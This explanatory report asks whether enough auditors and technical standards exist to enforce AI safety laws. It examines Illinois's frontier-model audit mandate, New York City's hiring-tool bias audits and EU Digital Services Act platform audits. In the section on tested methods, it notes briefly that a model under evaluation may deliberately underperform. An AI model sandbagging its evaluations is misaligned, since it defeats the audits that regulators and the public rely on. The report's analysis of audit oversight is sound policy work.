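# Are there enough auditors and technical standards to enforce AI safety laws?

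## What an AI audit is and what it needs

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI developer or AI system against stated criteria, ending in a signed conclusion. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to rely on audits to enforce AI rules. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. Starting in 2028, it requires the largest developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Act's safety requirements. California and New York already regulate these developers, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) found the three states' laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement.

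Later that month, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) pointed out in a *Chicago Tribune* column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the Act calls for auditors of "demonstrated competence" but creates no licence, registry or board to admit or discipline them. Accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against written controls, but they have yet to add expertise in frontier models to that method. Specialised testing labs have the expertise, but they test models and do not normally attest to compliance, and many have research ties to the developers. Malackowski and Malackowski think the Act forbids such ties, but it forbids a financial interest, which a research relationship need not involve. They also co-founded an AI assurance company and would gain from a new profession. Their question still needs an answer, and that answer depends on what counts as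 an audit.

### Audits, evaluations, certificates and inspections

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, complained in *Assessing AI* (2025) that writers often use the terms auditing, evaluation, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and assurance interchangeably.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Researchers might give a model several hundred virology questions, or try to trick it into writing malware, and report how often it succeeded. The result need not relate to any rule, and a score of 60 percent on a virology test doesn't by itself break a law. An audit checks whether the evidence shows that a developer has followed a particular rule or lived up to a particular claim. Some official definitions don't separate the two terms this clearly. The *Glossary of Terms* of the National Telecommunications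 and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, defines an AI audit as an evaluation of performance or process "against transparent criteria", and those criteria are what distinguish an audit from other evaluations.

A certification body audits an organisation against a published standard and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that customers can rely on without reading the audit report. An auditor outside a certification scheme can give a more qualified result, for example that a developer met most of its obligations but departed from two of them, with reasons. Government inspectors can usually demand entry and documents by law, and their findings can lead directly to a penalty, whereas a private auditor sees only what a statute or contract entitles it to see and cannot fine anyone. Government staff also test models themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage,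 Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outside audits of frontier developers should work, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

Who does the checking also matters. In a first-party check, the developer examines itself. In a second-party check, a customer examines its supplier, as when a bank tests a chatbot before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both the developer and its customers. Even if a developer's internal audit department reports separately from the product teams, its checks are still first-party, and Brundage and colleagues do not accept them as independent.

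A law that requires proof of compliance needs a third-party audit, because the regulator has to learn whether a developer met a rule from someone who loses nothing by reporting that it didn't. Evaluations supply part of the evidence, especially where the rule itself requires safety tests. Certification can help once the requirements are settled enough to write into a standard. The state has to keep the power to inspect and punish, but the other work can be divided in different ways. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists current American proposals that range from audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve systems before release. Brundage and colleagues want private firms to do most of the auditing under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire and keep people with the necessary skills. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI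 models, so they have a stake in this proposal, but the hiring problem they describe is real.

### How an audit works

Shea Brown, of the audit firm BABL AI, recommends that AI audits follow ISAE 3000, the international standard that auditors in other fields already have for assurance work on subjects other than past financial statements. As Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, the standard separates five roles: the party responsible for what is being examined, whoever measures it, whoever commissions the audit, the practitioner who gives the opinion, and the people who will rely on that opinion. One organisation can fill several roles. In Illinois, for example, a frontier developer will be responsible for its own compliance and will also commission and pay for the audit, while the public and the state's Attorney General rely on the result.

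A developer's frontier AI framework explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, and to release no model until a named executive has approved the results. The auditor first turns this promise into audit criteria, which are statements precise enough that two competent auditors would reach the same result. "The developer tests its models responsibly" is too vague to be a criterion. A suitable one would be "For every model released this year, the developer completed the listed tests before the release date and the named executive approved the results in writing." Brown notes that ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Auditors can presume that criteria from a recognised body are suitable, but in AI there are usually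 no such criteria, so the auditor has to develop some for the job and defend them.

The auditor then gathers evidence, starting with a full list of the year's releases. The list should preferably come from a source other than the safety team, so that it includes any model the team forgot. The auditor also collects test logs and dated approvals, and interviews staff. This evidence is used to test the controls, which are the steps that should prevent or catch a failure. The main control here is the executive's approval. The auditor tests its design by checking whether an engineer could release a model without it, and its operation by checking whether it came before every release. The auditor may also rerun some of the developer's safety tests and compare results. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors in a draft and have its objections recorded. They would also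 have auditors draw adverse inferences when a developer withholds evidence without good reason, as financial auditors do.

Auditors reach their conclusion by judging how serious the departures are as well as counting them. A skipped weapons test on a major model plainly matters, while an approval that arrived an hour late on a minor update may not. Auditors call a departure "material" when it is serious enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the report. Under the Illinois Act, the report similarly covers whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations.

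Every conclusion also carries a level of assurance, meaning how confident the auditor claims to be, which depends on the evidence gathered. Professional standards recognise two levels. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion that the developer complied in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. The levels differ largely in how much work the auditor does. For example, a control such as the review of suspicious conversations might operate thousands of times a year. If an auditor checks 25 reviews at random and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 11 percent, since at that rate a sample of 25 would contain no failures about one time in twenty. Lowering that upper limit to 1 percent takes about 300 checks with no failures.

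Random samples also offer little protection against a developer that hides a model, because the model won't be on the list the auditor samples from. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a finer scale for frontier developers, with four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, they expect auditors to catch mistakes more often than deliberate deception. The public has long mistaken clean financial audits for guarantees against fraud, and people could easily misread an AI audit report in the same way if it doesn't state its level of assurance.

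### Checking the organisation and testing the model

The audit in the example above covers an organisation's procedures, so an auditor could confirm every approval and still not know whether the model is safe. Brown makes the same point about ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company can hold the certificate and have excellent documentation, yet still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results. Similarly, a developer with a weak framework could pass the Illinois audit. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes that audit as checking whether a developer follows its own published framework, without assessing the model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate.

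Testing the model directly raises a different problem, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Brown concedes that auditors have no settled rule for how many answers they need to sample. By the arithmetic above, an auditor who wants 95 percent confidence that a model gives a forbidden answer less than once in 10,000 prompts needs about 30,000 prompts without a failure. The result holds only for prompts like those in the sample, and someone trying to misuse the model will look for others.

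A sound test of one model can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that a part is taken for the whole. The auditor may have tested the flagship model while a riskier one runs inside the company. Engineers may connect the tested model to a new tool the following week, or loosen a filter. Thieves may copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour, and run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore make the whole company the main unit of an audit, while Brown considers the behaviour of particular systems more consequential. Both support both kinds of work, and which should take priority depends on the rule. If a law limits how far a hiring tool's results may differ between groups, someone has to measure the results. If a law requires a developer to follow its own safety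 procedures, the auditor has to examine the company, and model tests serve as evidence that the procedures were worth following.

### The chain of trust

A regulator that accepts an audit relies on people it does not supervise day to day. In established fields, a chain of institutions makes this reasonable. A standards body writes a standard that specifies what to check, and a certification body checks a company against it. An accreditation body checks the certification body and officially confirms that it is competent and impartial. The regulator can then rely on the certificate without repeating the work. The European Union has built its AI Act around this arrangement. Harmonised standards, written at the European Commission's request, are meant to specify in detail what to check.

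An AI audit needs both a precise standard and an accredited certifier. An accredited certifier working from a vague standard will issue vague certificates, even if its staff are honest. A precise standard is also of little use if anyone can claim to have applied it.

After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards for the auditors of listed companies and oversee their work. Brundage and colleagues want a comparable "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. But NTIA warned in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) that credentials that are too strict, or in too few hands, could restrict the supply of evaluators. It suggested that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on its quality. Openness works best when readers can see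 and judge the methods. However, much of the evidence from a frontier developer is confidential, so outsiders will have to trust whoever saw it.

### Five conditions of readiness

To work, an audit mandate needs qualified people, measurable criteria, tested methods, sufficient access and supervised independence in place when the duty takes effect. Strength in one of these does little to make up for the absence of another.

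An AI audit needs people who know how to gather and weigh evidence and can tell a good safety test from a poor one. Brown finds that the firms best able to assess AI technically often lack deep training in assurance, and that firms with that training often lack the technical expertise. Anthropic, a frontier developer, told NTIA that talent is concentrated inside private AI labs. Without enough qualified people, developers wait for the same few auditors, or a firm signs off on technical work that nobody on its team understands.

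Measurable criteria are scarce for frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues know of no accepted set detailed enough for auditing it. Developers' own promises often do not help. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes one that begins "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer keeps whether or not it asks for any. The Illinois Act requires a detailed assessment of "internal controls" but does not define the term. Under criteria this vague, auditors end up confirming that documents exist, and two firms can examine the same developer, disagree, and have no way to settle who is right.

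Even when a criterion is clear, auditors need a tested method for measuring it. According to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may deliberately underperform. One way to test a method is to check whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, which Brundage and colleagues recommend tracking. Flaws in an untested method are hard to spot because it can produce a precise-looking score that has little to do with how the model behaves in use.

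Sufficient access means access to everything the criteria require: release records, internal test results, staff, and sometimes the model without its safeguards. Without it, an auditor ends up signing a report that repeats the developer's statements. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 could only send a model prompts and read its replies. The Illinois Act entitles auditors to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though developers may restrict copying and note-taking.

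Auditors' independence needs supervision because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the client. The Illinois Act forbids fees that depend on the result, but the developer still picks and pays the auditor. Rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier auditors can stay within that limit with so few developers to serve. Without an outside body to inspect audits and remove bad auditors, developers can shop for a lenient one, and CDT fears the system may protect AI companies more than it protects people. However, NTIA expected that demand for auditors who are both qualified and fully independent could exceed supply, and that looser rules might bring in more auditors but make audits less effective.

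## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began to enforce it on July 5, 2023. Measurable criteria looked like the easiest of the five conditions of readiness to meet here, because the city told auditors which figure to calculate.

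The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to help employers decide whom to hire or promote. It applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers could use identical software and the law could cover only one of them, depending on how much weight each gives the output.

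An employer may use a covered tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the agency's guide to the law, the employer must then publish a summary of the audit on its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, how often the tool selected them, and how many applicants were of unknown sex or race. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

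Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation, and Wright and colleagues note that violations could be counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. If they are counted per tool, an employer that ignored the law for a year would owe at most $547,500 for each tool.

DCWP describes an independent auditor as someone who exercises "objective and impartial judgment". It rules out anyone who works for the employer or the software vendor, has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a direct or material financial interest in either company. The city sets no similar requirements for competence. An auditor needs no licence, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors.

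### The impact ratio

For each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, the auditor works out a selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most successful group gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 200 women and 250 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 60 of the women and 100 of the men. The selection rates are 30 percent and 40 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies use to spot possible discrimination in hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can keep using the tool under this law as long as it publishes the figure, although other laws against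 discrimination still apply.

The ratio does not reflect sample size. If the tool in the example treated women and men alike, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. If 6 of 20 women and 10 of 25 men had advanced, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap that large would arise by chance about half the time. DCWP has set no requirement for statistical significance.

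Some tools only score applicants. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls this unrealistic because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33, and the audit would miss this disparity.

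The required figures also leave out age and disability, and they don't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Applicants can't compare the tool with the human recruiters who might otherwise decide, because nobody has to publish the recruiters' ratios.

### Few audits, and no way to tell why

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues tried to measure how many employers were complying. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, then added the country's top 100 internship providers and employers they already knew had posted audits. They removed those far from New York and randomly selected 391 of the remaining 511. Acting as job seekers, 155 students then spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

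The search and follow-up emails to employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample leans towards employers that recruit graduates, so these rates may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. Including employers that had already posted audits would tend to push the rates up.

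A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, so we can't conclude that about 95 percent of these employers did. The employer may not use such software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may have posted the audit somewhere that a job seeker wouldn't find in half an hour. Less innocently, it may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers to keep private. A missing notice proves even less, because employers can send notices by email or post. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

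Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Either the tools were mostly fair or employers with bad results kept them private. Wright and colleagues cannot prove the second explanation, but auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a legal reason to withhold bad results. A ratio of 0.7 does not violate Local Law 144, but once it is public, a federal agency or a rejected applicant can use it in a discrimination case that may cost far more than the city's fines.

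Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it seems to, because the earlier reports averaged about 30 ratios each. Even if only one ratio in 40 is low, roughly half of such reports could contain one. The tools therefore look much better when judged by the share of ratios that are at least 0.8 than by the share of audits with no ratio below 0.8.

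### How auditors worked

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviews help explain the odd results in the published audit reports, though the accounts are self-reported and some auditors with published audits declined to take part.

Auditors often had trouble getting the data. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendor that built the tool often holds the data. One auditor said they had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get it, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race, and believed that this made bias impossible. DCWP forbids auditors to fill such gaps by guessing, but interviewees told Groves and colleagues that people still inferred race and sex from names. One client with no data on sex assumed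 that its applicants were half men and half women, like the US population.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 percent of the published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits the applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest. Such gaps can change the result. If another 50 women had applied in the example above without giving their sex, and the tool had rejected them all, it would have advanced 60 of 250 women, or 24 percent, and the impact ratio would have been 0.60 instead of 0.75. If it had advanced all 50, the ratio would have been 1.10.

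Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants were unknown. In 70 percent of cases, the true ratio could have been below 0.8. They concede that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. If these applicants divide between groups as the known ones do, the figure drops to 28 percent, which is still far above the share of low ratios that Wright and colleagues found in the posted reports.

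Auditors also disagreed about how to apply the formula, so two of them could publish different results from the same data. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group, so it should never exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54 percent of audits, mostly because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison. DCWP lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. Suppose two large racial groups have selection rates of 30 and 40 percent, and a third group has only five applicants, three of whom advance. An auditor who compares everyone with the third group's 60 percent will report 0.50 for the first group, while an auditor who leaves the third group out will report 0.75. If the second auditor still lists a ratio for the third group, it will be 1.5.

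The rules on data are even looser. An employer with too few past applicants can use pooled data from other employers or "test data", and DCWP requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits revealed nothing about the hiring tool. Real data can be sampled selectively. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy to pick rows from a client's records that gave "stellar results", though the auditor would not do so. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, attribute such problems to rules that leave auditors to decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

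Many clients first wanted to know whether they needed an audit. Interviewees called the definition of a covered tool a huge loophole, and those who had followed the drafting blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers.

They disagreed as much about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried out the audit, some advised on fixing the tool afterwards, and a few certified that other people's audits were sound. Several did more than one of these jobs and saw no conflict. Others pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit. Two interviewees refused to call themselves auditors, partly because helping clients prepare paid better. Some employers had another in-house department do the audit and called it independent, which DCWP's definition rules out.

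The law had some good effects. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had begun to document their systems and discuss bias for the first time. One interviewee compared the law to a first pancake, which comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

New York's experience doesn't show whether there were enough auditors. Bloomberg Government's *New York City's AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023) described employers and auditors "scrambling to comply" in the law's first weeks. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations behind the 44 reports, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and Brown's firm, BABL AI) produced more than half. That was enough for the few employers that published audits, but nobody knows how many more would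 have needed one under a clearer definition.

### The Comptroller's audit

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations. Its guide asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, which applicants can hardly do if the employer never disclosed the tool. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the agency when they published in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

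In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, published an audit of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state's auditors tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line, about hiring tools, and three-quarters of their calls never reached DCWP.

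The state's auditors also reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies that DCWP had already checked. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations, though none has been established in an enforcement case. Because both offices reviewed the same companies, differences in the sample cannot explain the gap. According to DLA Piper's account of the audit, the explanation is that DCWP's staff had not used the agency's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

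DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions and write down its procedures. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This last promise matters most because DCWP can't judge whether the law covers a tool without seeing how the employer uses it. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI sells bias audits and would benefit if employers took the advice.

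The law was still in force in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers at Nelson Mullins, discussed the Comptroller's findings in a review of AI rules for employers. Since then, the main sign of change has come from DCWP. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency, which has gained money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. This is only weak evidence that cases under Local Law 144 will follow, because DCWP also enforces many other consumer and worker protection laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees, which could supply evidence for reform but won't make employers publish audits.

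Better enforcement has a limited effect while employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer gives it, and putting all audits in one public repository. Groves and colleagues want duties for vendors and professional standards for auditors. These proposals would leave the impact ratio unchanged, and they target the right problems. New York's precise metric was not enough to create a working audit regime, because employers could decide they didn't need an audit, and the city hardly checked the data or the auditors behind the published figures.

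## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors of online platforms wide access and subjects them to independence rules, but leaves them to work out what many of the audited duties mean in practice. This is roughly the reverse of New York's approach, which prescribed a formula and left almost everything else open. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These include Facebook, TikTok, Amazon's store and Google Search. In August 2026, the European Commission (the EU's executive) added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

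Article 37 of the Act requires each of these services to commission and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. It is probably the closest precedent for auditing frontier AI developers, because it made private audits of complex algorithmic services compulsory before there was a settled method for them. The first audit of Google Play covered a period beginning on August 28, 2023, but the detailed rules for auditors, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023), date from October 20 of that year. After the first reports had come out, Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) were still considering which methods auditors could use to examine the broadest duties.

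### The rules for auditors

An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. It also needs proven expertise in risk management and enough technical competence to examine the service. Several firms can pool their expertise if each is independent. The platform itself has to check that its auditor meets these conditions, and no public body licenses the auditors.

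Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. It must then provide access to all the data, algorithms, test environments, staff and premises that the work requires, and may not influence the auditor's methods or samples. These rules entitle auditors to far more access than most outside evaluators of frontier models had at the end of 2025.

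For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The conclusion requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance used in the profession. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) points out that auditors have few precedents for giving this much assurance about qualitative corporate systems, even in environmental and social reporting. An auditor who can't reach that level has to explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a negative opinion doesn't show how many duties the platform failed.

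According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, platforms publish the audit report and their response to the auditor's recommendations three months after the audit is complete. ChatGPT's first audited period begins four months after its designation, and its auditor has a year from then to finish, so the first report should come around the end of 2027.

### Who did the audits and what they concluded

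The first 19 audit reports appeared in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that three of the Big Four accounting firms wrote 17 of them. EY audited ten services, including Facebook, Instagram and five Google products, while Deloitte audited four and KPMG three. The consultancy FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the busiest bias auditors in New York, audited Wikipedia.

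In the second round, a year later, only two of the 19 changed auditors. X moved from FTI to BDO, another accounting firm, and AliExpress moved from KPMG to FTI. The market therefore supplied audits quickly, mostly from firms that already had an assurance business. However, Zornetta questions whether those firms had the expertise to judge content moderation.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most complete count of audit results. It covers KPMG's own audits as well as those of its competitors.

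| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Audits by EY, Deloitte and KPMG | 17 of 19 | 16 of the same 19 services |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |

Zornetta's table for the first round lists 39 duties as "not compliant" and another 93 as "partly compliant", a result that the EU rules don't provide for. Together they make up 11 percent of the duties on which auditors reached a conclusion, which matches KPMG's figure. The "not compliant" duties alone would give a much lower share. The "partly compliant" entries are therefore probably negative conclusions with a milder label.

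The percentages also leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Zornetta's table has 110 of these, about 8 percent of the duties that applied. In 53 cases, all at Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress, the auditor declined to reach a conclusion because the Commission was already investigating. In the other 57, mostly at Booking.com and the fashion retailer Zalando, the auditor lacked evidence. Both reasons recurred in the second round, when EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

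Auditors most often reached negative conclusions on concrete duties. In the second round, 43 percent of reports had a negative conclusion on the duty to promptly tell people who report content what the platform decided and how they can contest it. About 5 percent had one on the much vaguer duty to assess systemic risks. Platforms may be better at assessing risk than at sending notices, but a late notice is also far easier to prove than a poor risk assessment.

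Comparisons between platforms are even less reliable. Wikipedia went from being the only service with no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them, under the same auditor. Part of the change may be due to how KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion per article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every duty in the article.

### How auditors tested for systemic risk

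Article 34 of the Act requires platforms to identify and assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and public health. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, but neither article defines an acceptable level of risk.

The European Commission's regulation gives auditors a list of questions. They have to examine how the platform judged the probability and severity of each risk, what sources it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. They also compare how the platform dealt with the risks before and after it introduced its safeguards. The list doesn't specify how well a platform must do to pass.

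In its first audit of YouTube, EY turned the duty into steps it could test, which Holznagel (2025) quotes from EY's report in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. EY inspected the criteria and thresholds that YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk, along with YouTube's reasons. It checked the code and documentation of YouTube's recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see, against YouTube's public description of them. It also read YouTube's written reasoning about deliberate manipulation of the service and found that YouTube had assessed this risk appropriately.

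In effect, EY checked whether YouTube had a documented method and had applied it to each risk. Two competent auditors could probably agree on that. But a platform could score a serious risk as minor, write down its reasons and still pass. Holznagel could not tell from the audit report whether EY had questioned YouTube's scoring criteria or formed its own view of the risks.

FTI asked more of X, expecting it to analyse how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data each affected its risks, and found basic gaps. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but never produced the assessment. X had also treated its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, which leaves more borderline posts online but limits their spread, purely as a safeguard. FTI thought that leaving the posts up might also create risks, and that X should have assessed both effects.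 FTI reached negative conclusions under both articles, and Albert found no other auditor that did so in the first round.

KPMG declined to say whether TikTok had met its main duties under the same articles. Readers of the three reports can't tell whether X managed its risks worse than YouTube or had a stricter auditor, and they learn almost nothing about TikTok.

Auditors also avoided setting their own thresholds. Platforms must carry out an extra risk assessment before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on their risks. Albert found that KPMG, Deloitte and EY, in their respective audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, all recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out these assessments. None named a feature that should have triggered one. Doing so would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

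In the second round of audits, 32 percent of conclusions on the duty to assess risks were positive and 45 percent were positive with comments, while auditors could not reach a conclusion in 18 percent of cases. KPMG attributed the many comments to the law's broad and subjective wording and called for more guidance.

### Benchmarks, procedure and paying clients

Under the Commission's regulation, auditors are to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Claire Pershan of the Mozilla Foundation, quoted by Zornetta, compared this to companies supplying the "answer key against which auditors will grade their homework". In its audit of Facebook, for example, EY copied its criteria from the text of the law and added Meta's definitions where Meta had them. The Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Meta defined this as starting at seven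 violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor thinks the benchmark is too lax, the European Commission still wants the auditor to conclude "positive with comments", reasoning that the comments could prompt the platform to improve the benchmark. The Commission also stresses that auditors must design their methods without influence from the platform. Auditors had little to work from besides the platforms' benchmarks, since the regulation did not define terms such as "material error".

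Holznagel doesn't accept this excuse. On this reading of the law, the platform's benchmarks can help with measurement, but the auditor still has to decide what the Act requires, and auditors will sometimes disagree, much as lower courts do. That would make auditors bolder without making their conclusions more consistent. The Commission can tolerate some disagreement because it treats audits as one of several sources of information, but a regulator that relied on the auditor's conclusion to decide whether a company had complied could not. Current practice has at least made the benchmarks public, so outsiders can now argue about whether seven violations is too many.

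Critics also object that auditors check procedures more than results. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. Holznagel considers these risks a reason to test the algorithms, but the Commission's regulation requires tests only when the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks them necessary.

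Simple tests might have found problems that the paperwork didn't reveal. The Act entitles users to a feed that isn't based on profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram don't keep this choice once users make it, and EY did not raise the problem in its report. But some auditors do judge the product itself. In the second round of audits, one failed a platform for manipulative design because it used infinite scroll and time-limited offers.

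Better audit results do not necessarily mean safer platforms. Negative conclusions fell by almost half between the two rounds, but in *From First to Second Iteration*, the civil society groups Liberties and EPD found no "substantive evolution" over the same period in how platforms' own reports dealt with risks to elections and public debate.

The practice of declining to reach conclusions during a Commission investigation comes from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The group advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many of these cases because the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no basis for the exemption in Article 37, and notes that by EY's own account Meta had cooperated fully. The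 coalition's argument has some merit when the law demands reasonable assurance, but FTI reached conclusions about X during an investigation, so it was possible to do so. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepts the practice.

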